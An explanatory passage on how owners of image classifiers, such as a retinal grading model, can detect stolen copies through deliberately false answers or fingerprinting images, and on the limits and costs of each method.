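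Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deliberately false. An attacker who sends 100,000 photographs then receives about 100 false labels. An unrelated ten-class model that matched these labels only by chance would match about 10, with a standard deviation of 3, so 50 matches from a suspect model would be hard to explain as coincidence. But the attacker with domain images who needs only 250 queries would usually receive no false labels.

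The false predictions also reach honest customers. At the same rate, the retinal grader would give one patient in 1,000 a false grade, and the paper warns that deliberate errors may be unacceptable in uses such as detecting malicious software. The provider could alter only the answers to suspicious queries, but would then need a reliable way to detect those queries.

In fingerprinting, the owner searches for altered images on which the victim model and its copies give the same answer. This requires no deliberate errors and no change to the victim or its training. The images are useful as evidence of copying only if independently trained models answer them differently.

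Both methods require the owner to find the copy and query it. They could expose a rival that sells access to a stolen retinal grader, which might discourage the theft. But a clinic chain that runs its copy on its own computers doesn't have to answer the owner's queries, and neither does an attacker who uses a copy only to prepare adversarial examples.
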